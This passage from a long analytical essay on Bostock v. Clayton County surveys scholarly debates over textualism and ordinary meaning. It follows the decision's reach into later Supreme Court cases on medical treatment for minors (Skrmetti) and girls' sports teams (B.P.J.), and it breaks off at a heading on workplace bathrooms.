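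In *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"*, the law professor Tara Leigh Grove (2022) argues that this defence misreads the opinions. She says the meaning the majority called unchanged was a general principle that an employer may not treat a person worse for actions or attributes it would tolerate in someone of another sex. Gorsuch never claimed that most people, in 1964 or at any other time, would have applied this principle to a gay employee, and he thought the matter irrelevant. Grove accepts that Kavanaugh's claims about people today can be tested, but the dissenters were mainly concerned with how the public of 1964 would have understood the law, which researchers cannot test by asking people now.

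This objection is stronger coming from Alito than from Kavanaugh. Alito relied on the laws and attitudes of 1964, and a definition printed at the top of a questionnaire cannot give respondents the attitudes of that time. Kavanaugh thought that "because of sex" meant the same in 1964 as in 2020, and he used the way people talk now as evidence of how they talked then. He can't easily dismiss a modern survey that contradicts him, although he could say that a wording experiment with a few stories is poor evidence of how people talk.

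Grove also doubts that textualists would like the results of a real 1964 survey. In *Cooper v. Delta Air Lines* (1967), a federal court in Louisiana upheld an airline's policy of firing stewardesses who got married. It said the discrimination lay "in the fact that the plaintiff is married" and that Title VII did not stop employers from favoring single people over married ones. Grove adds that some officials in the 1960s took the same view of discrimination against women with young children, and that almost no one in 1964 would have seen sexual harassment as sex discrimination. She suspects that many judges and lawyers today would call all three textbook examples of sex discrimination. If the public's answers in 1964 were binding, the courts would have decided many of these cases wrongly. Yet Alito accepted the result in *Phillips*, which concerned women with young children.

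A few scholars would avoid the difficulty by asking what a statute's language means now, rather than what it meant when enacted. The law professor Frederick Schauer, whom Grove cites, has proposed a textualism of this kind. Under this approach, Macleod's respondents would be the right people to survey. Most textualists reject the idea because it would let a law change without a vote in Congress.

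### Word counts and dictionaries

Texts from the 1960s can show how people used the word "sex" around 1964, when Congress passed Title VII. Researchers can find such texts in a corpus, a large searchable collection usually sorted by year and type of publication. They can count how often a word occurs in a given period, list the words that appear near it, and read a sample of passages to sort them by sense. Passages containing "sex" might concern the difference between men and women, sexual activity, or both.

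In *The Meaning of Sex*, Eskridge, Slocum and Gries (2021) used a corpus and found that people in 1964 did not use "sex" only for biological distinctions between men and women. They argue that none of the opinions in *Bostock* defined the word properly. If they are right, the employees conceded too much when they accepted the employers' definition for the sake of argument. Firing someone for their sexuality might be "because of sex" in a broader sense, and the court would not need to compare the employee with anyone else.

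This evidence matters little to the justices' disagreement, though, because they all assumed the narrow definition and disagreed about what followed from it. The broader usage also does not settle which sense Title VII uses. The Act refers to "such individual's" sex, and people who speak of an individual's sex nearly always mean whether the person is male or female, even if they use the word "sex" alone for much else. Alito had rejected the broader senses for Title VII, and counting how often each one occurs in print does not refute his reading, because readers choose a word's sense from the sentence it appears in.

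Frequency of use is also a poor guide to what a word covers. Newspapers mention sparrows more often than emus because people have more reason to write about them, but an emu is still a bird. A search of American publications from the early 1960s would probably turn up almost no passage that describes firing a gay man as discrimination because of sex. That result would be consistent with Alito's claim about readers at the time, but equally consistent with few writers having considered the question. The search would probably also find no passage that describes sexual harassment as discrimination because of sex.

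Tobia and Mikhail, whom Grove quotes, point out that a corpus normally contains only published writing, a tiny fraction of the language people used at the time. Grove also cites Matthew Jennejohn, Samuel Nelson and Carolina Núñez, who found a structural gender bias in the Corpus of Historical American English, one of the main collections that lawyers use. That bias is a serious defect in a dispute about what the public understood by sex discrimination, since women were half of that public.

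Dictionaries did little to decide *Bostock*, because both sides accepted that "because of" means "by reason of", which leaves open what the employer's reason was. They are also generally weaker evidence than judges' use of them suggests. In one study, James Brudney and Lawrence Baum concluded that dictionaries add at most modest value to the Court's interpretations. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff who draft laws and found that the drafters do not consult dictionaries. In a separate experiment, Tobia found that people's understanding of ordinary terms departs systematically from both the dictionary definition and the corpus data. Grove, who collects these findings, also cites a more hopeful suggestion from the law professor Lawrence Solum that surveys, corpora and dictionaries can be used to check one another and give strong evidence when they agree. On *Bostock*,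 each has been used to answer a different question, so they don't agree in any simple way.

The Supreme Court is still interested in such evidence. Critics of its 2025 decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, a case about regulating gun kits, allege that the majority drew heavily on a brief by linguists.

### Ordinary people and the reasonable reader

Grove's main objection would remain even if someone had a perfect record of how people understood the statute in 1964. She argues that "ordinary meaning" is a legal concept that judges developed to distinguish a word's everyday sense from its technical one. Textualists look for it by asking how a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand the law. Deciding what that reader knows is a normative choice that survey responses cannot settle.

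Grove questions whether surveys should settle a statute's meaning, using one about another law as her example. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Court held that the Federal Communications Commission's power to "modify" a filing requirement did not let it exempt every long-distance company but one. Shlomo Klapper, Soren Schmidt and Tor Tarantola described the law to 534 people and asked whether a similar exemption for phone companies was allowed. Fifty-two per cent thought it was, agreeing with the dissent. Grove asks how large a majority would have to be to fix a law's meaning, whether 60 per cent or 90. She also asks why a random sample should decide at all, since the statute is directed mainly at an agency and the companies it regulates, which know the industry's history.

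The objection about audience is weaker for Title VII, which governs ordinary workplaces and protects people who are not experts. But even here textualists have not settled whose understanding counts. McGinnis and Rappaport (2024), in *What Is Original Public Meaning?*, find the same uncertainty among originalists, who interpret the Constitution by its meaning at enactment, as textualists do with statutes. Some look for the meaning a text had for the lay public and others for the meaning it had for people who know the law, and McGinnis and Rappaport think the choice can change the outcome of important cases.

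Supporters of surveys have a strong reply, which is that fair notice means little if judges read a law in a way the public would not expect. Grove answers that the law has never equated fair notice with actual notice, since ignorance of the law is generally no defence. She also points to an experiment by Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse, who found that members of the public regard law as a special language and tend to defer to legal experts about what statutes mean. Respondents who think this way might say, when asked in everyday terms, that Bostock was fired for being gay and not for being a man, and still expect a court to read "because of" as lawyers do.

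## Whether textualism is one method or several

The justices in *Bostock* disagreed about who the reasonable reader is and what that reader knows, and textualism has no rule for choosing between their views. Some scholars think the opinions follow different methods that share a name. Others think textualism is a single method that leaves many decisions to the judge, or that one side applied it wrongly. A few think, based on the case, that judges need more than the text.

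Justice Kagan said in 2015 that lawyers are "all textualists now". Seven years later, dissenting from a decision that limited the federal government's power to regulate power plants, she retracted the claim: "It seems I was wrong" (quoted in Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site). Tobia (2023), in *We're Not All Textualists Now*, describes what lawyers share as a thin commitment to starting with the text. That is too little to define a method, since Judge Katzmann started with the text in *Zarda* and still found some use in legislative history.

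According to Desai, textualists focus on readers but also have a stricter commitment to keeping interpretation separate from common-law reasoning, in which judges develop the law from one decision to the next. Gorsuch has some trouble meeting this commitment because he took the meaning of "because of" from earlier decisions. He could reply that a reasonable reader knows what courts have held a statute's words to mean, but a reader in 1964 could not have known *Gross* or *Nassar*, which were decided more than forty years later.

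### Two methods under one name

Grove (2020), in *Which Textualism?*, argues that the majority and the dissents followed different methods. Gorsuch's approach, which she calls formalistic textualism, parses the words closely in their semantic context and gives little weight to other concerns. She finds that both dissents use flexible textualism, which also considers social context and practical consequences. The two methods also use canons, the presumptions that courts apply when they read statutes, differently. In a Jotwell review of Grove's article, Krishnakumar explains that formalistic textualism allows only a closed set of normative canons. Flexible textualism allows many more, including the doctrine that a court may depart from the words to avoid an absurd result.

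Alito's dissent fits the flexible label well. It describes how the country treated gay people in 1964, and by Krishnakumar's count it also spends eleven pages on the consequences of the ruling and sixteen more listing other statutes whose meaning he feared it would change. Gorsuch, by contrast, wrote that "it's no contest" when a statute's express terms give one answer and considerations outside the text suggest another.

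Grove recommends the formalistic version, mainly to protect the standing of the courts. Under Article II of the Constitution, the President and the Senate choose judges, so politics affects who becomes a judge. Under her reading of Article III, those judges should then be independent and decide cases apolitically. Judges naturally feel pressure to follow their political preferences, and that pressure is easier to resist under a method that lets them consider little besides the text. Grove adds that neither textualism nor purposivism reliably favours one political side. Early courts that rejected claims of sexual orientation discrimination under Title VII did so on purposivist grounds.

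Gorsuch and Roberts, both appointed by Republican presidents, ruled for the employees in *Bostock* although a Republican administration had argued for the employers. Krishnakumar calls it tempting to see this as proof that textualism constrains judges, but she points out that the majority and the dissents reached opposite results from the same dictionary definition. A vote against a judge's expected politics is evidence that something other than politics moved the judge, but it doesn't show that the text allowed only one answer, since the three dissenters also claimed to follow the text.

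Grove's two labels also do not fit the opinions neatly. Before Alito turned to history, he argued from the text alone, in a way that a formalistic textualist could accept. Kavanaugh's central claim was about how people use a phrase, so he needed no evidence about attitudes in 1964. Grouping the two dissents together hides a disagreement almost as large as the one between Alito and Gorsuch.

Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia (2023), in *Textualism's Defining Moment*, answer Grove by describing at least three modes of textualist analysis, and say that all the textualist justices move between them. In a strict mode, judges look for the conventional meaning of the most relevant words. In a pluralist mode, they also consider precedents, agency interpretations and evidence from the legislature. In a normative mode, they begin from a constitutional or statutory baseline and require the government to show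 especially clear authority for departing from it.

Justice Thomas usually defines words one by one, as Gorsuch does, yet he joined Alito's dissent in *Bostock*. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), a case about water rights under an 1868 treaty, Gorsuch relied on historical circumstances, while Alito and Thomas joined an opinion by Kavanaugh that, in the view of Eskridge and colleagues, ignored them. Thomas and Gorsuch also abandoned their word-by-word approach when the Court blocked a federal workplace rule on COVID-19 vaccination. Eskridge and colleagues think the workplace safety law plainly authorised the rule, since the law allowed emergency standards against "grave danger" from harmful agents.

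These switches are consistent with Grove's classification, because a judge can use different methods in different cases. But they weaken her argument from legitimacy, because a method cannot relieve political pressure on a judge who is free to choose another one next time. Grove can answer that judges should therefore commit to the formalistic version. In *Bostock*, though, a judge who had done so would still have had to decide whether to compare a gay man with a straight woman or with a lesbian, and close attention to the words does not settle that. In her Jotwell review, Krishnakumar doubts that formalistic textualism can constrain judges as Grove hopes. She would rather have judges consult more kinds of evidence, so that each kind can check their biases.

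### One method with many unsettled choices

Eskridge and colleagues trace the disagreement to decisions that textualism requires but gives no clear rules for making. They count twelve:

1. which text to interpret;
2. which date to read it from, and whether to look for its concept or for the cases people expected it to cover;
3. whether to build its meaning from single words or take a clause as a whole;
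4. whether to prefer ordinary or technical meaning;
5. what linguistic evidence to use;
6. whether to read it broadly or narrowly;
7. what surrounding text counts as context;
8. what materials outside the statute to admit;
9. which precedents to follow;
10. which substantive canons to apply;
11. how to resolve conflicts between statutes;
12. when to use an "escape hatch".

*Textualism 3.0* (Nourse, 2019) shows how the choice of which words in a statute to focus on can decide a case. In *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey* (1991), a hospital that had won a civil rights suit wanted the losing side to pay its expert witnesses. The statute let the winner recover an "attorney's fee as part of the costs". Scalia, writing for the majority, focused on "attorney's fee" and cited dozens of other statutes in which Congress had mentioned witness fees separately. Justice John Paul Stevens, in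 dissent, also argued from the text, but he focused on "costs", which in everyday speech covers all the expenses of a suit. Congress partly overrode the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also added the "motivating factor" test to Title VII.

A year before *Bostock*, when the Court had just divided 5–4 in several cases with both sides arguing from the text, Nourse concluded that textualism "harbors opposites." She called such splits a sure sign that a text has no plain meaning. Kavanaugh argued in *Bostock* that Congress names sexual orientation separately when it wants to protect gay people. His argument has the same form as Scalia's argument about witness fees in *Casey*. Both Kavanaugh and Gorsuch can therefore claim to follow Scalia, Kavanaugh in comparing statutes and Gorsuch in parsing words.

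In *Bostock*, the justices could work from the 1964 provision or from the 1991 amendment. Eskridge and colleagues think Gorsuch was entitled to rely on the older text because the employees would win under either. The dissenters denied that Title VII covered these employees, so they had to address both provisions. Alito did, but Kavanaugh never mentioned the amendment, even in the footnote where he quoted what he called the full statute. The omission is a flaw in his opinion, but it probably didn't affect the result, since he could have answered the amendment as Alito did.

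The relevant date is harder to settle. Alito chose 1964, but Clayton County is a local government, and Title VII did not cover government employers until Congress amended it in 1972. Eskridge and colleagues don't see how 1964 could be the right year. They write that by 1972 thousands of gay people had come out and were demanding equal treatment, so Alito's picture of public attitudes was already out of date.

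A textualist can fairly reply that the 1972 amendments changed which employers the law covers but left the words "because of such individual's … sex" as they were. If the meaning of those words depended on when the law first covered each employer, they could mean one thing for Clayton County and another for the private companies that employed Zarda and Stephens. That odd result suggests that 1964 is the better date for the phrase. But the amendments still weaken Alito's method, which relies on what the public would have thought the law did. He offered little evidence of how the public in 1972 would have read a law that now covered county governments.

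Eskridge and colleagues restate the dispute over expected applications in terms from linguistics. They call Alito's approach extensional, because it looks to the cases people would have thought the law covered, and Gorsuch's intensional, because it looks to the concept in the law. They prefer Gorsuch's approach and cite Robert Bork, a judge and leading originalist, in support. Bork accepted that those who ratified the Fourteenth Amendment saw no conflict between racial equality and segregated schools. He still thought the Court was right to end segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), because the amendment adopted the principle of equality and segregation turned out to be incompatible with it.

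A judge who looks for a principle in the text can state it narrowly or broadly. Gorsuch stated it narrowly, as a rule that an individual's sex must not be a reason for dismissal. According to Eskridge and colleagues, the lower courts that ruled for gay employees saw the law's concept as the elimination of rigid gender roles. A broader principle covers Bostock's case more easily, but it also more closely resembles the law's purpose, which textualists say they don't enforce. An intensional approach explains why surprising results can be faithful to the text, but it leaves the judge to decide how general the principle is.

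Gorsuch and Kavanaugh repeated their disagreement about words and phrases a year later in *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021). An immigrant who stays in the country for ten years can ask the government to cancel his deportation, but the clock stops when he receives "a notice to appear". The government had sent Agusto Niz-Chavez the required information in two documents. Gorsuch held that "a" notice means a single document. Kavanaugh answered that people can submit "a job application" in installments, and a notice can arrive the same way. This is some evidence for Grove's view that the two justices have different methods. But in another 2021 case, Gorsuch relied on legal sources to hold that a refinery can receive an "extension" of an exemption that has already lapsed, and Justice Barrett dissented, relying on ordinary dictionaries.

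Eskridge and colleagues tallied the votes in nineteen recent statutory cases in which textualists disagreed. Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch, three of the Court's most committed textualists, were each in the majority only seven times. Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority fifteen times, and they voted more often with Sotomayor and Kagan than with Thomas and Gorsuch. So the disagreements were not simply between the Court's liberal and conservative wings. The tally doesn't measure how often textualists disagree, because it includes only cases in which they did.

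Krishnakumar studied 637 cases from the Roberts Court's first fifteen and a half terms. She found that a clear majority of the justices, including every one widely considered a textualist, regularly used interpretive tools that textualist theory rejects. The Court often relied on present-day sources, although the theory calls for a statute's meaning at enactment. It also relied heavily on legal doctrine, although the theory emphasises everyday speech. She does not think more discipline would fix this, because some of the theory's aims conflict. For example, keeping a statute's original meaning makes the law stable over time but can surprise people who read the words today.

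Eskridge and Nourse (2021) are harsher, accusing judges of "textual gerrymandering", which means suppressing some relevant texts, picking others apart and choosing the context that gives the result they want. In *Bostock*, the attitudes of 1964 helped Alito and the Title VII precedents helped Gorsuch. Gorsuch's treatment of the 1991 amendment is a counterexample, because he set aside that text, which was easier for the employees, and argued from the harder one.

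Textualists can fairly object that every method leaves choices to the judge. A purposivist must decide whose purpose counts and how broadly to describe it. Disagreement also does not prove that a question has no answer. Stephen Sachs, a law professor and originalist, says that an approach can be right about the law even if it is hard to apply well. On that view, some of the twelve choices have correct answers that judges have missed. But this reply weakens textualism's claim to restrain judges, because a correct answer does little to constrain a judge who has no agreed way to recognise it.

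### Is one side not textualist?

Alito thought Gorsuch had abandoned textualism rather than applied it differently. He compared the majority opinion to a pirate ship that "sails under a textualist flag" but actually represents a theory Scalia had condemned, that courts should update old statutes to fit current values. Appeals courts began accepting claims like the plaintiffs' only after public opinion had changed, which gives the charge some support.

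That timing is suspicious, but the reasoning of the opinion does not look like updating. Posner openly said he was updating the statute in *Hively*, whereas Gorsuch argued from the employers' definition of "sex". Changing attitudes may explain why judges accepted the argument when they did, but they do not show whether it is correct.

*Unleashed and Unbound*, an article published by the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, compares the majority opinion in *Bostock* to living originalism, a theory of constitutional interpretation that holds judges to the original meaning of the text but lets later generations work out how to apply its principles. The article sets aside what it calls "unconfirmable speculation" about why the majority voted as it did, and argues that *Bostock* extends the theory beyond the limits its own academic supporters recognise. The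 comparison is apt in one way, since Gorsuch applied an old rule to cases that few people had foreseen. But living originalism is most useful for broad constitutional phrases such as "equal protection", and a ban on dismissal "because of such individual's … sex" leaves much less for later generations to fill in.

The dissenters are open to a similar accusation. Krishnakumar notes that both cited failed bills that would have added sexual orientation to Title VII. Textualists usually distrust such material, because a failed bill has not passed both houses of Congress or gone to the President. Alito also discussed legislative history, describing how Howard Smith, an opponent of civil rights, came to propose adding "sex" to Title VII. He was answering other people's arguments, and Kavanaugh said he used the bills only as evidence of how English is used. Still, neither dissent is purely textualist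 if citing such material departs from textualism.

Katie Eyer, a law professor who supports the ruling, argues in *Textualism as an Equality Practice?* (2026) that textualism protected the employees in *Bostock* from an exception the statute does not contain. Judges have often narrowed laws won by subordinated groups, she writes, because they could not imagine that Congress meant to change so much. Following the text gives such groups at least a thin kind of equality before the law, so someone who cares about equality might want textualist judges. Applied to *Bostock*, her argument assumes that the text covers gay employees, which Alito disputes on textual grounds.

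Supporters who think the dissents simply erred can point to how simple Gorsuch's argument is, which led Dorf to wonder why the decision was not unanimous. In the more cautious *Dimensional Disparate Treatment*, Eidelson thinks the criticisms of the majority are misplaced but admits that the Court never gave a coherent general account of what it means to act "because of" an attribute. If he is right, the dissenters' mistake was about discrimination and had little to do with how to read statutes. Two judges could agree entirely on interpretive method and still disagree about whether a rule against same-sex relationships is a rule about sex.

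Berman and Krishnamurthi observe that most commentators thought the ruling for Bostock was right and credited textualism for it. They agree that it was right, but only for reasons that a textualist cannot use. They want courts to weigh other considerations along with the text, an approach they call pluralism.

A textualist can resist this argument in two ways. Koppelman thinks the text does lead to the majority's result, which would make the argument's premise false. Alito would deny that the result was good law, and he would say that an attractive outcome is no evidence of what Congress enacted. Even so, Berman and Krishnamurthi's reading counts against the idea that one side made an obvious mistake. They sympathise with the result and still read the text roughly as the dissenters did, so their reading is hard to blame on hostility to the employees.

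### Going beyond the text

In 2023 the law professor William Baude gave the Scalia Lecture at Harvard. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 2023 Scalia Lecture* (2023) lists "the reductio ad Bostock" first among the lecture's subjects. The phrase plays on reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a position by showing that it leads to an unacceptable conclusion, and suggests that some people now treat *Bostock* as such a conclusion for textualism.

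Baude defends textualism as broadly correct. In the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Beyond Textualism? on SSRN*, he derives it from two ideas. The first is positivism, by which he means that judges should follow law that comes from outside themselves, so they should follow the text and not make policy. The second is formalism, the recognition that a rule can be wider or narrower than the reasons for adopting it, so judges should follow the text even where the people who enacted it would have wanted something else. He argues that both ideas sometimes require more than the text, because American law includes unwritten rules about how to read statutes and about the background against which legislatures write them. Without those rules, he warns, textualists cannot explain how to avoid both literalism and opportunism.

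In *Bostock*, Kavanaugh accused Gorsuch of literalism, and Gorsuch feared a form of opportunism in which courts make exceptions that deny unpopular groups a statute's protection. An established unwritten rule could in principle settle this dispute. If American law had long held that a general prohibition does not reach a practice the public universally accepted, the dissenters would have had a legal basis for their objection. If it had long held the opposite, as Gorsuch thought cases like *Yeskey* and *Oncale* showed, their objection would have failed. Judges already use unwritten law of this sort when they read "because of" to mean but-for causation.

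The weakness of Baude's approach is that judges have to find the unwritten rules, and they can disagree about those at least as easily as about words. He concedes that recognizing unwritten law has risks, but he thinks denying it does too. His approach gives the *Bostock* dissenters a stronger argument than readers' surprise at the result, but they would have to show that their rule was already law.

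Pojanowski (2026), in *Faces of Formalism*, traces the problem to the idea of constraint. He distinguishes two things that people want from textualism: a formalism of authority, which binds judges to the original source of law, whatever it takes to understand that source correctly, and a formalism of method, which binds them to a predictable, rule-governed procedure. Pojanowski argues that the two can diverge, because careful inquiry into an original source does not reduce to simple rules, and simple rules can lead a judge away from the source, although textualists have often assumed that one formalism brings the other.

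Pojanowski applies this distinction to *Bostock*. Gorsuch followed the formalism of method, so he saw the dissenters' use of context as disguised purposivism. The dissenters followed the formalism of authority and saw his almost algorithmic procedure as covert updating. This explains, as the other accounts do not, how both sides could sincerely accuse each other of abandoning the same method. Pojanowski thinks authority should come first where the two conflict, but that method should keep some place.

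The distinction captures the tone of the opinions better than the detail of their reasoning. Gorsuch also argued from authority, since he said that only the words on the page had passed Congress and received the President's approval. Kavanaugh wanted citizens to be able to predict what the law requires, which is one of the benefits claimed for formalism of method. And Gorsuch's procedure stopped being algorithmic when he had to decide which of the employee's traits to hold fixed, because greater concern for authority would not have settled which comparator Congress had enacted.

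### Five choices in three opinions

The table shows the choices that matter most in *Bostock*. Each entry describes what a justice did in this case, which may differ from what he does in other cases.

| Choice | Gorsuch | Alito | Kavanaugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of meaning | Single terms, which he then combines | The phrase, together with its history in the campaign for women's rights | The whole phrase as people use it |
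| Kind of evidence | Dictionaries and Title VII precedents | Dictionaries, and the laws and attitudes of 1964 | Everyday speech, and later statutes, bills and executive orders |
| The reader's background knowledge | The Court's earlier decisions | What an average American knew and believed in 1964 | How people talk, in 1964 and today |
| Whether legal usage governs | Yes, for "because of" | No; he accepts a broader causal test but thinks it makes no difference | No; he cites legal texts as evidence of ordinary usage |
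| What stays fixed when the employee's sex changes | The sex to which the employee is attracted, or the gender the employee identifies with | Sexual orientation or transgender status | He does not need to decide, because he grants the literal argument for the sake of argument |

Changing one entry at a time shows which choices decided the votes. If Kavanaugh had built the meaning from single terms, he would have lost his objection to the literal reading and needed a new argument to dissent. Alito could have adopted Gorsuch's choices in the first four rows and still dissented on his textual argument alone, and only adopting Gorsuch's choice in the last row would have changed his answer. Gorsuch could have read the statute as of 1964, without any later precedents, and reached the same result as long as he still took "because of" to mean but-for causation and kept the same comparator. With Alito's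 comparator, he would have had to rule for the employers.

Gorsuch and Kavanaugh therefore disagree about textualism, and a better theory of ordinary meaning might resolve their disagreement. Gorsuch and Alito disagree mainly about what counts as the same employee with a different sex, a question that none of the twelve choices on Eskridge and colleagues' list directly addresses.

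## The questions the decision left open: medical care, sports and bathrooms

*Bostock* settled little beyond whether an employer may fire someone for being gay or transgender. The employers had warned that a loss would affect other laws against sex discrimination, as well as separate bathrooms, locker rooms and dress codes. Gorsuch replied that those laws were not before the Court and that he did "not purport to address bathrooms, locker rooms, or anything else of the kind". Since then, Justice Barrett has replaced Ginsburg, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson has replaced Breyer, and the Court has ruled on medical treatment and school sports. Those rulings were only partly predictable from the but-for test or from each justice's way of reading statutes.

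### Medical treatment for minors

In 2023 Tennessee barred healthcare providers from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to let them live as "a purported identity inconsistent with the minor's biological sex" or to treat distress arising from such a mismatch. The challengers sued Jonathan Skrmetti, by then the state's attorney general, who had criticised the *Bostock* majority in 2020 for ignoring context. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025).

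The challenge to Tennessee's law rested on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, not on a statute. Under that clause, a law that classifies people by sex must survive intermediate scrutiny, which means it must be substantially related to an important government objective. Most other laws need only a rational basis, which almost any plausible justification supplies. A central question was therefore whether Tennessee had classified by sex, and the but-for test seems well suited to answering it.

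Suppose a minor whose sex at birth was female wants testosterone in order to live as a boy, which Tennessee forbids. If a court imagines the patient as male but keeps the wish to live as a boy, neither forbidden purpose applies. If it instead keeps the mismatch between the patient's sex and the wish, the patient becomes a boy who wants hormones in order to live as a girl, and Tennessee forbids that too. As in Bostock's case, a court can't change the person's sex without changing something else.

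Chief Justice Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's opinion in *Bostock*, wrote the majority opinion in *Skrmetti*. According to Syracuse University's teaching edition, *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), he held that the law distinguishes between medical procedures, not between men and women. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) reports that he also found no classification by transgender status. If the law is described this way, a court asking whether a patient's sex changes the outcome keeps the purpose of the treatment fixed, so sex is not a but-for cause.

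This choice has a better justification than the employers had in *Bostock*. A boy who is content to be a boy needs a medical reason, such as delayed puberty, to get testosterone, so the imagined boy differs from the real patient in his condition as well as his sex. The straight woman whom Gorsuch put in Bostock's place needed no such extra fact. But nobody can tell whether a treatment has the forbidden purpose without knowing the patient's sex, and Gorsuch had made the same point about the box on the employers' application form.

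The concurring justices disagreed with Roberts about whether the test should be used in the case. According to Dorman and Vadum (2025), Alito thought the majority had gone too far in applying *Bostock*'s reasoning to the Equal Protection Clause, and he did not join that part of the opinion. Thomas still thought the reasoning was flawed in itself, and said that extending it would "dramatically" change how the Court reads the clause. The ABA Journal reported that Alito, unlike the majority, concluded that the law targets transgender people, but held that such a law needs only a rational basis. Barrett, joined by Thomas, would have applied the same lenient standard even if the law did target them.

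Sotomayor dissented, joined in full by Jackson and in part by Kagan. She argued that the law discriminated by sex, and that laws singling out transgender people deserve heightened scrutiny in any event. The first of the two comparators supports her argument about sex, because in that comparison Tennessee allows a boy what it denies a girl.

*Supreme Court Gets Equal Protection Question Right in Skrmetti*, a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, welcomed what it took to be a narrow restatement of *Bostock*. On its reading, Title VII stops employers from accepting behaviour in one sex that they reject in the other, and it creates no new protected class. That reading is close to what Gorsuch wrote in 2020, but it does not settle what counts as the same behaviour, which depends on the choice of comparator.

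Gorsuch's textualism is a theory of how to read statutes, so it offered little guidance in *Skrmetti*, which concerned a constitutional clause. He voted with Roberts and wrote no opinion. Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the majority, and Democratic presidents had appointed the three dissenters. A guess based on party would therefore have got every vote right, though in *Bostock* it would have been wrong about Gorsuch and Roberts.

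### Girls' teams and transgender athletes

*West Virginia v. B.P.J.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 30 June 2026, came closer to *Bostock* because it involved a statute with similar words. Title IX, enacted in 1972, bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating "on the basis of sex". In 2021 West Virginia limited girls' and women's teams, from middle school through college, to students whose sex at birth was female. B.P.J., a transgender girl who had taken puberty blockers and then hormones, wanted to run cross-country and track. She competed while the case went on, and recently won a state championship in girls' shot put. A federal appeals court had ruled for her on Title IX.

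Kavanaugh wrote for the six justices who ruled against her on every point. He said the ordinary meaning of "sex" in the early 1970s was biological sex and not gender identity, "particularly in the sports ...", and cited, among other evidence, a 1973 opinion that called sex "an immutable characteristic". He also noted that Congress in 1974 told the responsible department to issue "reasonable provisions considering the nature of particular sports", and that in 1975 the department allowed "separate teams for members of each sex" in contact sports and wherever teams choose players by skill. He reasoned that the department allowed separate teams because of physical differences between the sexes, and that schools may therefore divide their teams by biological sex.

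B.P.J. barely disputed the definition. She also accepted that schools may keep most boys off girls' teams, but asked for an exception for transgender girls who had taken puberty blockers or hormones. Kavanaugh answered that the texts "do not say (or even hint)" that schools must make one. Gorsuch had similarly told the employers in *Bostock* that silence in a general rule does not create an exception. The argument helped the employees in *Bostock* because the general rule was a prohibition, and it helped the state in *B.P.J.* because the rule was a permission.

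The opinion also differs from Kavanaugh's dissent in *Bostock*, where he accused the majority of looking up words one at a time. Here he began with the meaning of a single word. He had less need to discuss the whole phrase, since the regulations addressed separate teams directly and the parties agreed on most of their meaning.

B.P.J. also relied on *Bostock*. Kavanaugh replied that Title VII generally requires employers to treat men and women without regard to sex, whereas Title IX authorises separate teams. He concluded that Title VII and *Bostock* were "not relevant in this very different statutory and factual context".

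Gorsuch joined that opinion in full and wrote separately that *Bostock* "supports, not undermines" the result. He said everyone in *Bostock* accepted that firing a person because of sex is discrimination, so the Court had to decide only whether firing someone for being gay or transgender is firing because of sex. In *B.P.J.* the parties disputed whether the treatment counts as unlawful discrimination at all, which nobody had contested in 2020. He thought it did not, because Title IX expressly allows separate living facilities for the sexes, and the regulations allow separate teams.

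Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, divided the question in almost the same way. She wrote that *Bostock*'s test determines whether sex was a but-for cause, but not whether the law forbids the action. If B.P.J.'s sex at birth had been female, she could have played, so the state excluded her because of sex. But Title IX permits this distinction, so her claim failed. Education Week (2026) noted that the three more liberal justices agreed, which made the Title IX result unanimous. The Court split 6–3 only on the Equal Protection Clause, where Sotomayor wanted the lower courts to determine first whether girls like B.P.J. have any athletic advantage.

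The table compares B.P.J.'s case with that of Aimee Stephens, the funeral home employee in *Bostock*, and with a bathroom rule. Each row shows what would happen if one fact about the person were different.

| Decision | Same gender identity, other sex at birth | Same sex at birth, other gender identity |
|---|---|---|
| Funeral home fires Stephens, a transgender woman | Woman whose sex at birth was female: keeps her job | Man who identifies as a man: keeps his job |
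| West Virginia bars B.P.J. from girls' teams | Girl whose sex at birth was female: may play | Boy who identifies as a boy: barred |
| Employer bars a transgender woman from women's bathrooms | Woman whose sex at birth was female: may use them | Man who identifies as a man: barred |

The decision reverses in all three rows of the second column, so sex is a but-for cause in each under Gorsuch's test. In the third column it reverses only for Stephens. This helps explain why Kavanaugh, citing *Skrmetti*, could say that the sports laws classify by sex and not by transgender status. He added that barring transgender students from a co-ed team would be a different matter. His reading is consistent with *Bostock*, which held that treating someone worse for being transgender always involves that person's sex. An employer or a school can still sort by sex without considering gender identity.

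Anyone who thought the but-for test decided the case would therefore have predicted the wrong result. Sex was a but-for cause as Gorsuch had defined one, but the plaintiff lost, and no justice voted for the Title IX claim. A close reader of the end of the 2020 opinion might have done better, because Gorsuch had warned there that other policies "might or might not qualify as unlawful discrimination".

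Gorsuch also argued from Congress's spending power, under which it passed Title IX. The Court holds that conditions on federal money bind a recipient only if Congress states them clearly, and Gorsuch found no clear warning that Title IX barred schools from limiting girls' teams by biological sex. He had used no such presumption in *Bostock*, where Title VII regulated employers directly. Eskridge and colleagues would call using this kind of presumption the normative mode of textualism. It is a sound reason to treat the two statutes differently, but it has nothing to do with what "on the basis of sex" means to an ordinary reader.

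The agreement on the result also leaves much in dispute. Jackson wrote that *Bostock* "plainly applies" to Title IX. She doubted that "sex" in Title IX means only sex at birth, because a transgender woman penalised for seeming aggressive is harmed by a stereotype about women. Gorsuch answered in a footnote that his account covers stereotype cases, because an employer who fires a woman for defying a stereotype acts partly on her biological sex. That reasoning covers a woman whose sex at birth was female, but it less clearly covers Jackson's example. Sotomayor said that she did not read the majority as allowing schools to expel transgender students or bar them from classes, which would be sex discrimination under *Bostock*. The majority did not decide whether schools may choose to let transgender girls play on girls' teams.

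### Bathrooms at work

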